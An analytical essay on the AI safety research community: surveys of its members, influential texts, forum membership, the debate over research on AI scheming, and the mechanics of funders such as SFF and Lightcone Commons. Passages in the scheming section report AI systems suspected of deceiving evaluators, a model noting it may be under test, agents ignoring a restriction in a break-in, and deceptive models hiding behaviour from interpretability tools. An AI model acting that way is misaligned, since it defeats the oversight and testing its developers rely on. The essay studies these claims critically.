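Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, studied how the community recruits people and develops its ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They traced the shared ideas to effective altruism, to the study of risks to human survival, and to longtermism, the view that the far future matters greatly.

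To illustrate the process, they describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows debates on the forums. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads forum papers on safety in her spare time. Eventually she notices that the same community is influencing companies, universities, journalists and politicians. Wang draws on this account and says the culture drives much of today's research and policymaking.

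The account is persuasive about how people enter the field, but it is weaker evidence that they agree once they are there. Ahmed and colleagues started with groups that these ideas had already brought together, and largely left out parallel communities such as AI ethics. Even people who read the same book in the same campus group can draw opposite conclusions about what to work on.

### Seventeen interviews

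For *Big Picture AI Safety*, a project on FAR.AI's website, an interviewer spoke to 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. All of them took the risk of existential catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, but the interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected.

In the field's best-known story, an AI system with goals its makers did not intend seizes power to help achieve them. Seven interviewees accepted this story to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about slower damage, such as extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be broadly like GPT-4, with improvements, while four expected something quite different. These counts are minimums, since not every topic came up in every interview.

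The experts also disagreed about the field's mistakes. Some thought it had encouraged a race by helping the leading AI companies, while others thought it had been wrong to campaign for a pause. Several of their criticisms, including insularity and too little independent thought, matched those made by outsiders.

The interviewer chose people partly for their variety of opinion, which would exaggerate disagreement. But nobody from MIRI, which many of the experts criticised, was available, so the most pessimistic part of the field is missing. The answers date from around the time of GPT-4, and the same people's views may have changed since.

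### Which agendas researchers favour

For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) collected answers from about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited on LessWrong. Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by practical methods for training and correcting models, then plans to have AI solve alignment, and lastly theory.

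They also predicted this ranking accurately, so they knew which agendas their colleagues favoured. Although they agreed on which agendas looked best, they generally did not think that alignment research was on track to succeed or that the existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

Their other predictions were less accurate. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, within five years, but they believed most of their colleagues did. A researcher with that mistaken belief might drop a slow project for fear that nobody else would see its point. Berg and colleagues work for AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, and interpret the results as support for such approaches. They released the anonymised data, so others can check that interpretation.

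O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to rank 105 technical areas. They invited 515 researchers to rate any they knew well, and 53 did so. The ratings, from 1 to 5, covered importance (whether solving the area's problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress). Multiplying the two averages gave each area a score out of 25.

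Tests for dangerous abilities scored very well, as did methods for monitoring AI agents. Several theoretical areas ranked near the bottom, but these were about how neural networks learn, so their scores are not evidence about agent foundations. The two-year limit also put slow work at a disadvantage. Eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows, scored 4.25 for importance but only 3.25 for tractability.

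The exact order means very little, because each area received only about five ratings on average. The top-ranked area, research on forecasting which abilities appear as models grow, scored 21.25 from three ratings of importance and four of tractability. One more neutral rating of its importance would have cut the score to 19.1 and moved it from first to joint fourth. Many of the people invited had written the key papers in the areas on the list, and the survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether they favoured their own subjects.

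The experts agreed most about evaluation, monitoring and detection, and least about how to put safety mechanisms into practice, which suggests that it is easier to agree that a danger should be measured than on how to remove it.

By February 2026, some of the field's leaders had moved further from technical work. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 attendees of an invitation-only summit. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with a median of 25. Forty-three wanted more resources to address the danger of people using AI to seize power. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less.

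Respondents could choose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14, while advocacy and policy ranked near the top. The question was about additional resources, so someone could consider technical research the most important work and leave it out because they thought it already had enough money.

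In their memos, some attendees treated using AI to do alignment research as a workable strategy, while others doubted that it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. Coefficient's large grant to Resolution, which plans to use AI for much of its research, is a bet that the strategy will work.

Polls posted in July by Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* found doubts about interpretability, one of the most popular research agendas. According to CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, 84 per cent of voters on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. A panel of 14 researchers was divided, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. One panellist thought hiding would be a problem only if developers trained models in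 ways that strongly encouraged it.

CaML, which researches how to make AI compassionate towards all sentient beings, admits that the panel was unusually interested in animals and extreme suffering. A commenter counted about five of the 14 panellists as mainly researching animal welfare or digital minds. The panel is therefore a poor guide to alignment researchers in general, and the forum's voters may not be researchers.

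### The texts that researchers share

Several texts have been influential in the field, but that doesn't mean researchers who disagree this much accept any one of them as the standard for settling their disputes. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his long Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join the field. Readers can finish a book convinced that a problem matters without knowing what a solution would look like.

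*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) names four papers as canonical, partly because each has more than 1,000 citations. They date from 2017 to 2022 and all concern training AI systems on people's preferences, typically by having people compare outputs. These papers come closer to Kuhn's exemplars than *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does, because they contain a method that worked and others could copy. However, they are exemplars for iterative alignment, and a researcher who fears a hostile system will object that such a system could learn to please its raters while keeping other aims.

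Introductory courses, such as BlueDot Impact's, give newcomers a shared vocabulary and set of arguments. But no course can yet offer a worked example of making a superhuman system safe.

Governments have sponsored more official texts. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 governments, gives policymakers a review of the evidence on AI risks. A companion document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), sets out what researchers should do about those risks. It drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The drafters began with proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other lists of priorities, circulated a draft, and revised it over several rounds of comments and a two-day meeting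 in Singapore in May 2026.

The document divides research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and preparing society for failures. The fourth became a separate heading in 2026, after a rise in misuse and accidents showed the limits of prevention. Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement on priorities.

That agreement is real, but the drafting process made it easier to reach. Participants could accept a broad list that included their own work without agreeing on what to cut. O'Brien and colleagues noted that the 2025 edition did not explicitly rank research directions. The 2026 edition excludes policy research, including the question of whether to halt development. No contributor lists MIRI as an affiliation. The glossary's definitions of words such as "alignment" apply only within the document, which avoids a dispute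 over how others should use them.

The Singapore Consensus therefore isn't an authoritative text, although it could become more like one. Its drafters hope it will inform research funding. If large funders required applicants to address its priorities, researchers would have to treat those priorities as a standard, whether or not they found its arguments convincing.

### Who can join the Alignment Forum

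The Alignment Forum is more selective than LessWrong, and researchers must earn "significant trust" from existing members to join, according to Transformer. Working on alignment professionally is not enough, and the site suggests posting a lot of excellent alignment content on LessWrong.

The forum is an invisible college in Crane's sense, but with a rule for admitting members. The rule rewards visible work over credentials, which helps outsiders without a university post. But existing members decide what counts as excellent, so someone who rejects their assumptions may find it harder to earn their trust. Membership also makes an agenda more visible, because Arb Research's review draws on the forum.

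In a 2023 post, David Krueger listed reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. Some said that everybody they wanted to talk to was already working with them, and others that they did not know how to write such papers or were too busy. Avoiding a slow review process can be sensible for someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years, but it also excludes the critics most likely to question the group's premises.

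### Scheming and the apes

The most pointed accusation of groupthink concerns research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers often relied on striking anecdotes and read human abilities into what the animals did. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences, but when he studied the recordings, he found that Nim had mostly been imitating his teachers' signs.

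Summerfield and colleagues see a similar danger in papers that attribute human motives to AI systems without a strong theory of what scheming is. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they add that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers claiming to find "rogue" behaviour. These authors belong to a close community that had already argued very powerful AI might arrive soon, so they may over-interpret what they see. Danchev and colleagues' findings about overlapping authors in drug research give this concern some independent support.

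The journalist Sigal Samuel pointed out in Vox that the critics take scheming seriously and want better evidence for that reason. Some researchers in the area also publish results that limit their own conclusions. The Singapore Consensus reports that when Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model often said it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not reliably show whether the model was aligned. A group that only wanted to confirm its fears could have presented the same behaviour as proof of scheming.

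Real incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, also provide evidence that does not come from staged experiments. But such incidents do not establish a hidden aim, because an agent can ignore a restriction while recklessly pursuing its assigned task.

It is harder to decide what would count as evidence against scheming. Navaie writes that a model's apparent success in a safety test may be evidence of deception. This is possible, but a researcher who treated both passing and failing as signs of scheming could never be shown to be wrong. Terrace's recordings were useful because he could learn from them that he was mistaken. Researchers on scheming could get some of the same protection by stating before each experiment which result would lower their confidence, and by asking people outside their circle to repeat the experiment.

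### Disagreement about evidence

Researchers can also agree about harms but disagree about how to study them. *Studying People to Study AI* examined attitudes to research with human participants, such as experiments, interviews and field studies. The team surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through a 2026 conference that both safety and ethics researchers attend.

The survey described four possible harms, including the erosion of people's skills and human extinction. Technical, governance and sociotechnical researchers (who study AI in its social setting) largely agreed about how severe the harms were. They differed more over how to gather evidence. Sociotechnical researchers clearly preferred studying the harms with people to methods such as automated benchmarks, while technical researchers had a weaker preference. Technical researchers also collaborated across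 disciplines less often.

Respondents in every discipline wanted to do more research with people than they were doing, so prejudice against the method is only part of the explanation. They rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle, at an average of 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, and lack of funding averaged 2.3. One interviewee had lost a major grant and could not run a study that would have cost $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. A grant-maker that counted papers per dollar would therefore have a strong reason to prefer computational work, which may help explain why nearly all safety papers rely on automated measurements.

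Fear of damaging one's career averaged only 0.9, but some interviewees described difficult situations. One student had an adviser who cared only about improving benchmark scores, and planned to work the topics that mattered into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. A theorist feared that colleagues would dismiss studies with people as "woman" research. The interviewees had volunteered and were probably more interested in human research than most, so their accounts are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

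### A written code for evidence

Navaie proposes to settle some of these disputes with written rules, the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment. Its eight principles include independent verification and a structured account of uncertainty. Conferences, funders and laboratories would score research against the principles on a three-level scale. Researchers could choose among four levels of disclosure, because publishing everything might help attackers or reveal company secrets. The code is meant to let outsiders check how researchers arrived at a claim of safety, but it would not certify any AI system as safe.

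Navaie's pilot, which found no independent checks in ten alignment papers, also gives some idea of what the code would change. Nine papers discussed limitations or the remaining risk. Only four reported worst-case results or deliberate attempts to make the method fail, and only one met the pilot's standard for openness. Researchers in this small sample usually admitted uncertainty but did much less to help others test their claims.

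In a separate trial on eight papers, different scorers applied the code consistently. Their agreement was 0.79 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Nobody has yet tested whether papers with high scores are more likely to be right.

The code would serve only partly as an authoritative text, because it specifies what good evidence looks like but leaves researchers free to choose their agendas. Its standard of evidence is not neutral either. Navaie assumes that failures could be catastrophic and that a system might deceive its testers, and researchers who expect mostly cooperative systems may consider the resulting standard excessive. Independent verification also costs money, which a company could afford more easily than a group of ten people pursuing their own agenda.

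Navaie recognises that a laboratory adopting the code alone would bear costs that its rivals avoided. A dominant grant-maker could solve this problem by requiring all its grantees to follow the code and paying for the checks. But that would impose a common standard on much of the field and reduce its variety, as Whitley predicts. Paying for replications without making the whole code compulsory would carry less of that risk.

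### How shared premises lead to different agendas

Researchers who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe can still disagree about what to work on, because that choice also depends on questions such as how soon the danger will arrive, whether it will come mainly from AI systems or from the people using them, and what evidence would be convincing. If the choice depended on five such questions, and 80 per cent of researchers gave the majority answer to each, independently of their other answers, only 33 per cent (0.8⁵) would give the majority answer to all five. Real answers tend to be correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but a field can agree substantially on every question and still be divided over what to do.

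Ahmed and colleagues can therefore be right about a common culture even though the surveys find so much dissent. Jha and colleagues trace conflicts between ideals of alignment to different values and different beliefs about where the threat comes from. They recommend that researchers name the specific harm they want to prevent and separate the ideal of alignment from whatever proxy they measure in an experiment, which would at least let two people know whether they disagree about a fact.

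Evidence can resolve only some of these disputes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who could revise their answers after seeing the group's. Their disagreements about who is exposed to which risks were largely factual. Disagreements about who should be responsible were largely about values, so more data would not end them. The experts also disagreed about the severity of some risks, including misalignment, and there is no historical record from which to estimate how often misalignment leads to disaster.

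Shared premises may get less scrutiny than disputed agendas. Interpretability researchers have rivals who are willing to explain why their tools could fail, but far fewer people on the same forums have a reason to argue that the field exaggerates the danger from AI.

### Who answers the surveys

Commenters on the survey of summit attendees objected to calling the attendees "AI safety leaders". One estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking in the field. Another listed five groups that think differently, including MIRI, PauseAI and academic machine-learning researchers, and an attendee thought about half of them were decently represented. The first commenter also complained that organisers had recommended memos about people using AI to seize power before asking attendees about that danger. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before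 reading the memos.

How well the survey represents the field depends heavily on who took part. In the survey, 73 per cent wanted more resources for preventing people from seizing power with AI. With a random sample of 59 people, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. But if the survey covers only 30 per cent of the field, as one person guessed, and nobody knows what the other 70 per cent think, the figure for the whole field could be anywhere from 22 to 92 per cent.

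A larger sample does not remove this problem unless it covers the right people. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, partly to find out whether a few powerful voices in the public debate represent the rest. The survey suits that question far better than a poll on a safety forum. But most AI researchers do not work on safety, so it cannot show which safety agendas safety specialists consider promising.

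A better survey of safety researchers would draw a random sample from the people who had published on each agenda and report each group's results separately. Asking the same people every year would show whether they changed their minds when new evidence appeared or when funding moved. The survey would still miss those who left because nobody would fund or employ them, unless the organisers kept track of people who stopped publishing.

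## Grant-making methods meant to spread bets, and how they have worked

Researchers who can't get funding eventually stop appearing in surveys, and several grant-makers have designed methods that could keep more of them working. Most of these methods give more people a say over who gets money. To sustain rival agendas, a method has to let decision-makers reach different decisions, allow an agenda rejected by one to be considered by another, and fund agendas for long enough to find out whether they work.

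### How the S-process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Jaan Tallinn has funded since 2019, uses a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes how it works:

1. Each evaluator states how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant, depending on how much the applicant already has.
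2. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their figures.
3. The funder states, in the same way, how much they value letting each evaluator direct the next dollar.
4. Software simulates the result of many possible ways of delegating the money.
5. The funder makes any final changes.

Suppose two evaluators, Ada and Ben, are considering a theorist, an interpretability team and a group that tests models. The table shows how much good they think each successive $10,000 would do, on a scale where 10 is excellent.

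| Evaluator and applicant | 1st $10,000 | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada: testing | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ada: interpretability | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ada: theory | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: testing | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: interpretability | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: theory | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The funder gives Ada and Ben $50,000 each, and they take turns allocating $10,000, starting with Ada. Ada's first two payments go to testing and Ben's first two go to theory. Ada then pays for interpretability, because she values its first $10,000 at 7 and a third payment to testing at 6. Ben pays for theory again and Ada returns to testing. On his fourth turn, Ben pays for interpretability, because he values a second payment there at 4 and another payment to theory at 3. Ada's last payment goes to testing and Ben's goes to theory. Testing and theory end up with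 $40,000 each, and interpretability gets $20,000.

Ada thinks the theorist's work is almost worthless, but the theorist gets as much money as Ada's favourite applicant. If both evaluators had to approve every grant, the theorist would get nothing.

One enthusiast can also get a project funded when everyone else on a larger panel prefers other projects. Suppose six evaluators have $10,000 each, and five share Ada's opinions. Ben's $10,000 still goes to the theorist. If the software averaged all six sets of figures and spent the same $60,000, testing would get $40,000, interpretability $20,000 and theory nothing. SFF distributes some of its money using such an average, which it calls a synthetic mean recommender. This accounted for 9 per cent of the total in 2024.

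The funder still has a lot of control. If it trusted Ben with only $20,000, the theorist would get $20,000, and if it never invited Ben, the theorist would get nothing, however well the software worked.

### How much SFF's evaluators disagreed in 2024

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran three panels in 2024, all of which could fund the same eligible applications. The Main Track had six evaluators. SFF chose three evaluators each for the Freedom and Fairness Tracks to focus on those values, according to its *S-Process Tracks* (2026).

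Only three of the 80 organisations on the published list received funding recommendations from all three panels. About 93 per cent of the Fairness Track's $2.26 million went to nine organisations that neither of the other panels supported. The Freedom Track gave 55 per cent of its $3.29 million to 22 organisations that neither of the other panels supported. These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because a panel with a small budget has to turn down projects it likes. Even so, one funder got very different decisions by asking people with different values.

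The round recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, even though two evaluators strongly objected and publicly disowned the grant.

The panels also disagreed with SFF's "speculators", who can each approve quick grants alone before a round starts. One of these grants gave $480,000 to a philosophy laboratory at the Australian National University, but the panels later put the right amount at $32,000. Manifund reports that about 40 speculators now have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. A speculator's approval guarantees an applicant a place in the next round, and over 95 per cent of the applications that evaluators assessed in past rounds had this approval. An unusual project therefore usually needs an enthusiastic speculator and an enthusiastic evaluator.

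Getting on the list did not always bring much money. The 22 organisations that only the Freedom panel supported received an average of $83,000 from it. One of them, MIRI, received $54,000, which would not pay for a serious test of any agenda. But almost every grant on the list was for general support, so grantees could change their plans without asking permission.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has since brought critics of the mainstream into the process. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists MIRI's Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares among the Main Track panellists. The Fairness Track panel included Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, who study the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. That year SFF also published recommendations beyond those Tallinn was funding, to help applicants find other donors (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025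 S-Process Round*, 2025). Publishing them costs very little and gives rejected work a second chance at funding, but only if another donor reads the list.

### The 2026 round

Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of the main 2026 round. They supported 114 organisations, giving more than twice what the organisers had expected. The table compares the final recommendations with the estimates the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave applicants.

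| Part of the round | Evaluators | Expected ($ million) | Recommended ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | 10–20 | 13.5 |
| Freedom Track | 3 | 2–4 | 31.2 |
| Fairness Track | 3 | 2–4 | 8.0 |
| Average of all evaluators | | | 10.4 |
| Total | 12 | 14–28 | 63.1 |

Three of the round's twelve evaluators, those on the Freedom Track, therefore directed almost half of the money. Each directed about $10.4 million, compared with $2.2 million for each Main Track evaluator. These amounts depend partly on the funders' weights, so Tallinn and Moskovitz probably valued the Freedom panel's judgement much more than the organisers had planned for.

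SFF also asked its evaluators to spend only about 30 hours on a round with more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes per application. They could share the detailed work, and at least one spent far longer than 30 hours. But evaluators with so little time are likely to rely on what they already know about an applicant, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

In September Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, said the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty", a backlash from some evaluators, and delays. He also said the company had not facilitated some grants that evaluators had recommended. The company doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would predictably inflame public debate about AI. Both limits are understandable, but the second is vague. It could affect campaigns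 to halt AI development much more than laboratory research, because campaigners try to alarm people.

SFF also set up an advisory panel of nine outside organisations, which it asked for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. It has named four: the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, the Foundation for American Innovation, and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. The first three received SFF money in 2024. Grantees know the field well, but they may be competing with the applicants they assess. The panel's opinions are not binding, and the company has said its earlier messages wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants.

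SFF announced its recommendations on 30 September. Three days later it withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, a researcher known for theoretical work on alignment, over public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He kept a speculation grant that SFF had already paid. A funder can reasonably choose whom to be associated with, but when one person leads a small agenda, that choice can also cut the agenda's funding for reasons unrelated to the research.

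SFF's average recommendation in 2026 was about $554,000 per organisation. A group of five people who cost $150,000 a year each would spend that in about nine months. Grantees can get more funding, but they must apply again each year, to different evaluators. This is much less secure than the five-year appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, where scientists' output exceeded their peers' only after four or five years.

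### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka helped build the S-process but came to think SFF had become too cautious. In July 2026 his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, launched a platform that opens a version of the S-process to any number of funders. According to Lightcone Commons, funders can see all the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit any money. They can follow one or more evaluators, bring their own, or choose projects themselves.

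When several donors like the same project, each would prefer the others to pay, since that leaves more money for the projects that only they support. Lightcone Commons also tries to solve this problem, by making donors share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $10 million and wants a project to get up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and wants it to get $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000, so the first pays about $67,000 in total and the second about $83,000.

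No funder or evaluator can block a grant that another funder wants to make. Evaluators don't have to read every application, which should reduce the strain that SFF's evaluators reported. Some people can also make urgent grants on their own authority. If the next round supports the same project, the first money it allocates goes towards repaying the person who took the risk.

Habryka had predicted $15–25 million for the first round, but by November the platform expected to distribute about $45 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million on the condition that other funders gave another $10 million. Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, said that funders had decided to grant it $275,000, so not all of the money is going to safety research.

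The platform's judgement is only partly independent of SFF's. Tallinn and Moskovitz fund both, and at least three of the fifteen evaluators Manifund listed in November (Scott Alexander, Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares) had also served on SFF panels in 2024 or 2025. A researcher who failed to convince them at SFF would face some of the same people again. But evaluators such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's most pessimistic figures, are unlikely to make the same choices as Coefficient Giving.

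Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money they direct. On $45 million that could come to $900,000, or an average of $60,000 each. Paying evaluators should attract good people and give them time to investigate. It also gives them a financial reason to recommend what the largest funders already like, because they earn nothing if no funder follows their recommendations.

Adding evaluators doesn't protect the field if the funders lose their money. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have large investments in AI, and asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude and would have guessed higher. Another suggested that the loss might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less useful if AI had slowed down.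 That may be true of work on urgent dangers, but theorists partway through ten-year projects would still need salaries.

### Grants that one person can approve

In regranting, a funder gives several people budgets to make grants on their own judgement. At Manifund, applicants post their proposals in public, and regrantors can fund them within days. Donors gave $7.05 million to about 167 projects through the platform in the first ten months of 2026, an average of $42,000 each. That total includes money from ordinary donors and other funds as well as regrantors. One regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, leads the $500,000 Falcon Fund, which aims to decide within a week and mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000.

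Regranting makes it easier to fund projects that only one person understands, but also bad projects. The FTX Future Fund used the method heavily in 2022, and Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, suspects that a similar "freewheeling" period has returned. He asked readers for the most harmful grants of the FTX period. That he had to ask four years later suggests that funders have little organised knowledge of how the experiment went. The fund's collapse also ended the experiment before many grantees had time to show results.

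BlueDot Impact makes even faster decisions, though its own staff run the process. Its Rapid Grants provide up to $20,000, with an application that takes about 15 minutes and a decision in five days on average. Grants for people changing careers usually start at $20,000 and can reach $200,000, with decisions taking 12 days on average. A researcher can find out within a week whether BlueDot will pay for a first experiment, whereas people who applied to SFF in April 2026 waited until the end of September for the main recommendations.

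Fast grants help people start work on an agenda but don't sustain it. BlueDot's larger Seed Grants last only 6 to 12 months, after which BlueDot introduces successful projects to funders such as Coefficient Giving and Longview. An agenda that those funders reject may have to stop just as it produces its first results. BlueDot can therefore support a wider range of beginners without changing which agendas grow large.

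A fund devoted to one subject can protect a small agenda more directly. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. Its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, and it has since paid $75,000 in prizes for work already completed. The sums are small, but people working on corrigibility don't have to compete with interpretability teams for them. The next round will run through Lightcone Commons.

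### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a process closer to ordinary scientific peer review, but its backers are unusually mixed. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists £27 million in support for its Alignment Project from government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, charities, and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total.

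More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. They invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them improve their plans, budgets and arguments for how the work would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, so about one applicant in thirteen got a grant. The average award is at most £450,000.

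The project's most distinctive contribution is bringing in established researchers from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how incentives and information could help people control AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on ways to make the outcome of training more predictable. Researchers with permanent university posts depend less on the next grant than people at small nonprofits do, and they can bring methods that the field's usual grantees don't know.

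The selection process is less varied than the list of backers. Every application had to meet the same criteria, and AISI's staff helped shape the proposals that reached the final stage, which probably made them better but may also have made them more alike. Someone who thinks technical alignment research is hopeless would find little to apply for. If AISI misjudges an agenda, all fifteen backers fund the same mistake.

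### Partial lotteries in public science

Some public and charitable science funders choose proposals partly at random, usually by rejecting weak ones and then drawing lots among some or all of the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began doing this in 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. From 2017, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation tried having a jury pick its favourites and a lottery choose further projects from those the jury considered good enough. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its panels can't separate proposals near the cut-off. The British Academy introduced a lottery for its small grants in 2022.

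Evaluations have found that many researchers accept funding lotteries. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of people who had applied for Explorer Grants. Of the 126 who replied, 63 per cent considered the lottery acceptable for those grants and 25 per cent did not. Only 40 per cent supported using one for other types of grant. Past winners were more favourable than losers, and 61 per cent of the people invited did not reply, so true support may be lower. Most respondents said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on the application, a disappointing result for anyone who hoped it would save researchers' time.

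The British Academy reported that its awards went to researchers from a wider range of institutions and ethnic backgrounds after it introduced a lottery. A change in who applied could explain some of this. These results don't show whether lotteries fund more original research, which was their main advantage in Avin's simulation.

Lotteries give funders a good way to measure what their grants achieve. Applicants who lose the draw passed the same quality check as the winners and missed out only by chance, so a funder can compare the two groups if it follows both for long enough.

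AI safety funders already run grant rounds that would suit a lottery. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project housed under Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applications. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing. A draw among the 91 would have given unfashionable agendas the same chance as popular ones and cost almost nothing to run.

### Two Coefficient Givings, or one twice as large?

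All these methods distribute far less money than Coefficient Giving does. Jack Lewars, who runs an advisory firm for major donors, argued in 2026 that donors should therefore build a second grant-maker as large as Coefficient. He would rather have two Coefficients in 2027 than one twice as large.

Lewars argues that when one funder dominates, a single programme officer can practically decide whether an organisation survives. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. He judges whether a field is too concentrated by asking whether another funder could take over as a grantee's main supporter. He adds that one organisation is poorly suited to assessing both $100,000 and $100 million grants, and that a scandal or a fall in one donor's fortune could damage the entire field.

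He also doubts that Coefficient could distribute the money expected from Anthropic's founders and staff, because large grant-makers rarely manage to more than double their giving in a year. A second organisation might therefore get the money to researchers sooner.

Lewars grants several objections:

- **Experienced grant-makers are scarce.** A new organisation might simply poach them from Coefficient, and its decisions would probably be worse at first.
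- **Both organisations might hire from one pool of people.** They could then make the same mistakes.
- **They would duplicate work.** Both would need to investigate the same applicants, and they might accidentally pay for the same thing twice.
- **Harmful projects would have another chance.** A dangerous proposal needs only one funder to misjudge it.

Lewars answers the first two objections by pointing to talented people outside the usual networks, including many of the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. He adds that donors could expand existing mid-sized funders instead of creating new ones. To the last objection, he replies that a handful of professional funders who consult each other are much safer than a hundred who don't, and that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a bad decision. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since his firm and his fund could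 benefit if donors followed this advice.

His case is strongest on dependence, because a second large funder could rescue grantees whom Coefficient had dropped, even if both employed similar people, provided the second still liked the work. It is weaker on blind spots. SFF's 2024 panels made very different choices while spending one man's money, so a funder can get varied judgement much more cheaply than by founding a rival. Coefficient could give several outside panels $50 million each and let them choose grants without its approval. That would help an agenda its staff had misjudged, but it would not protect grantees if Moskovitz stopped giving.

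Discussing applications also has a drawback, because two funders who discuss every one may gradually come to agree about all of them. They could use software like Lightcone's to avoid paying for the same project twice without agreeing on what is worth funding.

### The methods against the three tests

| Method | Do decisions differ? | Can a rejected agenda find money? | Does the money last? |
|---|---|---|---|
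| SFF's S-process | Yes, strongly in 2024 | Yes, with one keen evaluator, but often too little for a real test | About a year at a time |
| Lightcone Commons | Probably, though some evaluators also advised SFF | Yes, if one funder agrees | Unknown; frequent rounds, but two main funders |
| Regranting at Manifund | Probably, since each regrantor decides alone | Yes, for small projects | Rarely, at $42,000 on average |
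| BlueDot's fast grants | Unclear, since one organisation decides | For a first attempt | Usually no more than a year |
| Alignment Project | Somewhat, because it draws on other fields | Only if it fits the shared criteria | Better, at up to £450,000 on average |
| Partial lottery | Yes, by chance | Yes, once it passes the quality check | Depends on the grant |
| A second Coefficient | Only if its staff think differently | Yes, at full size | Potentially for many years |

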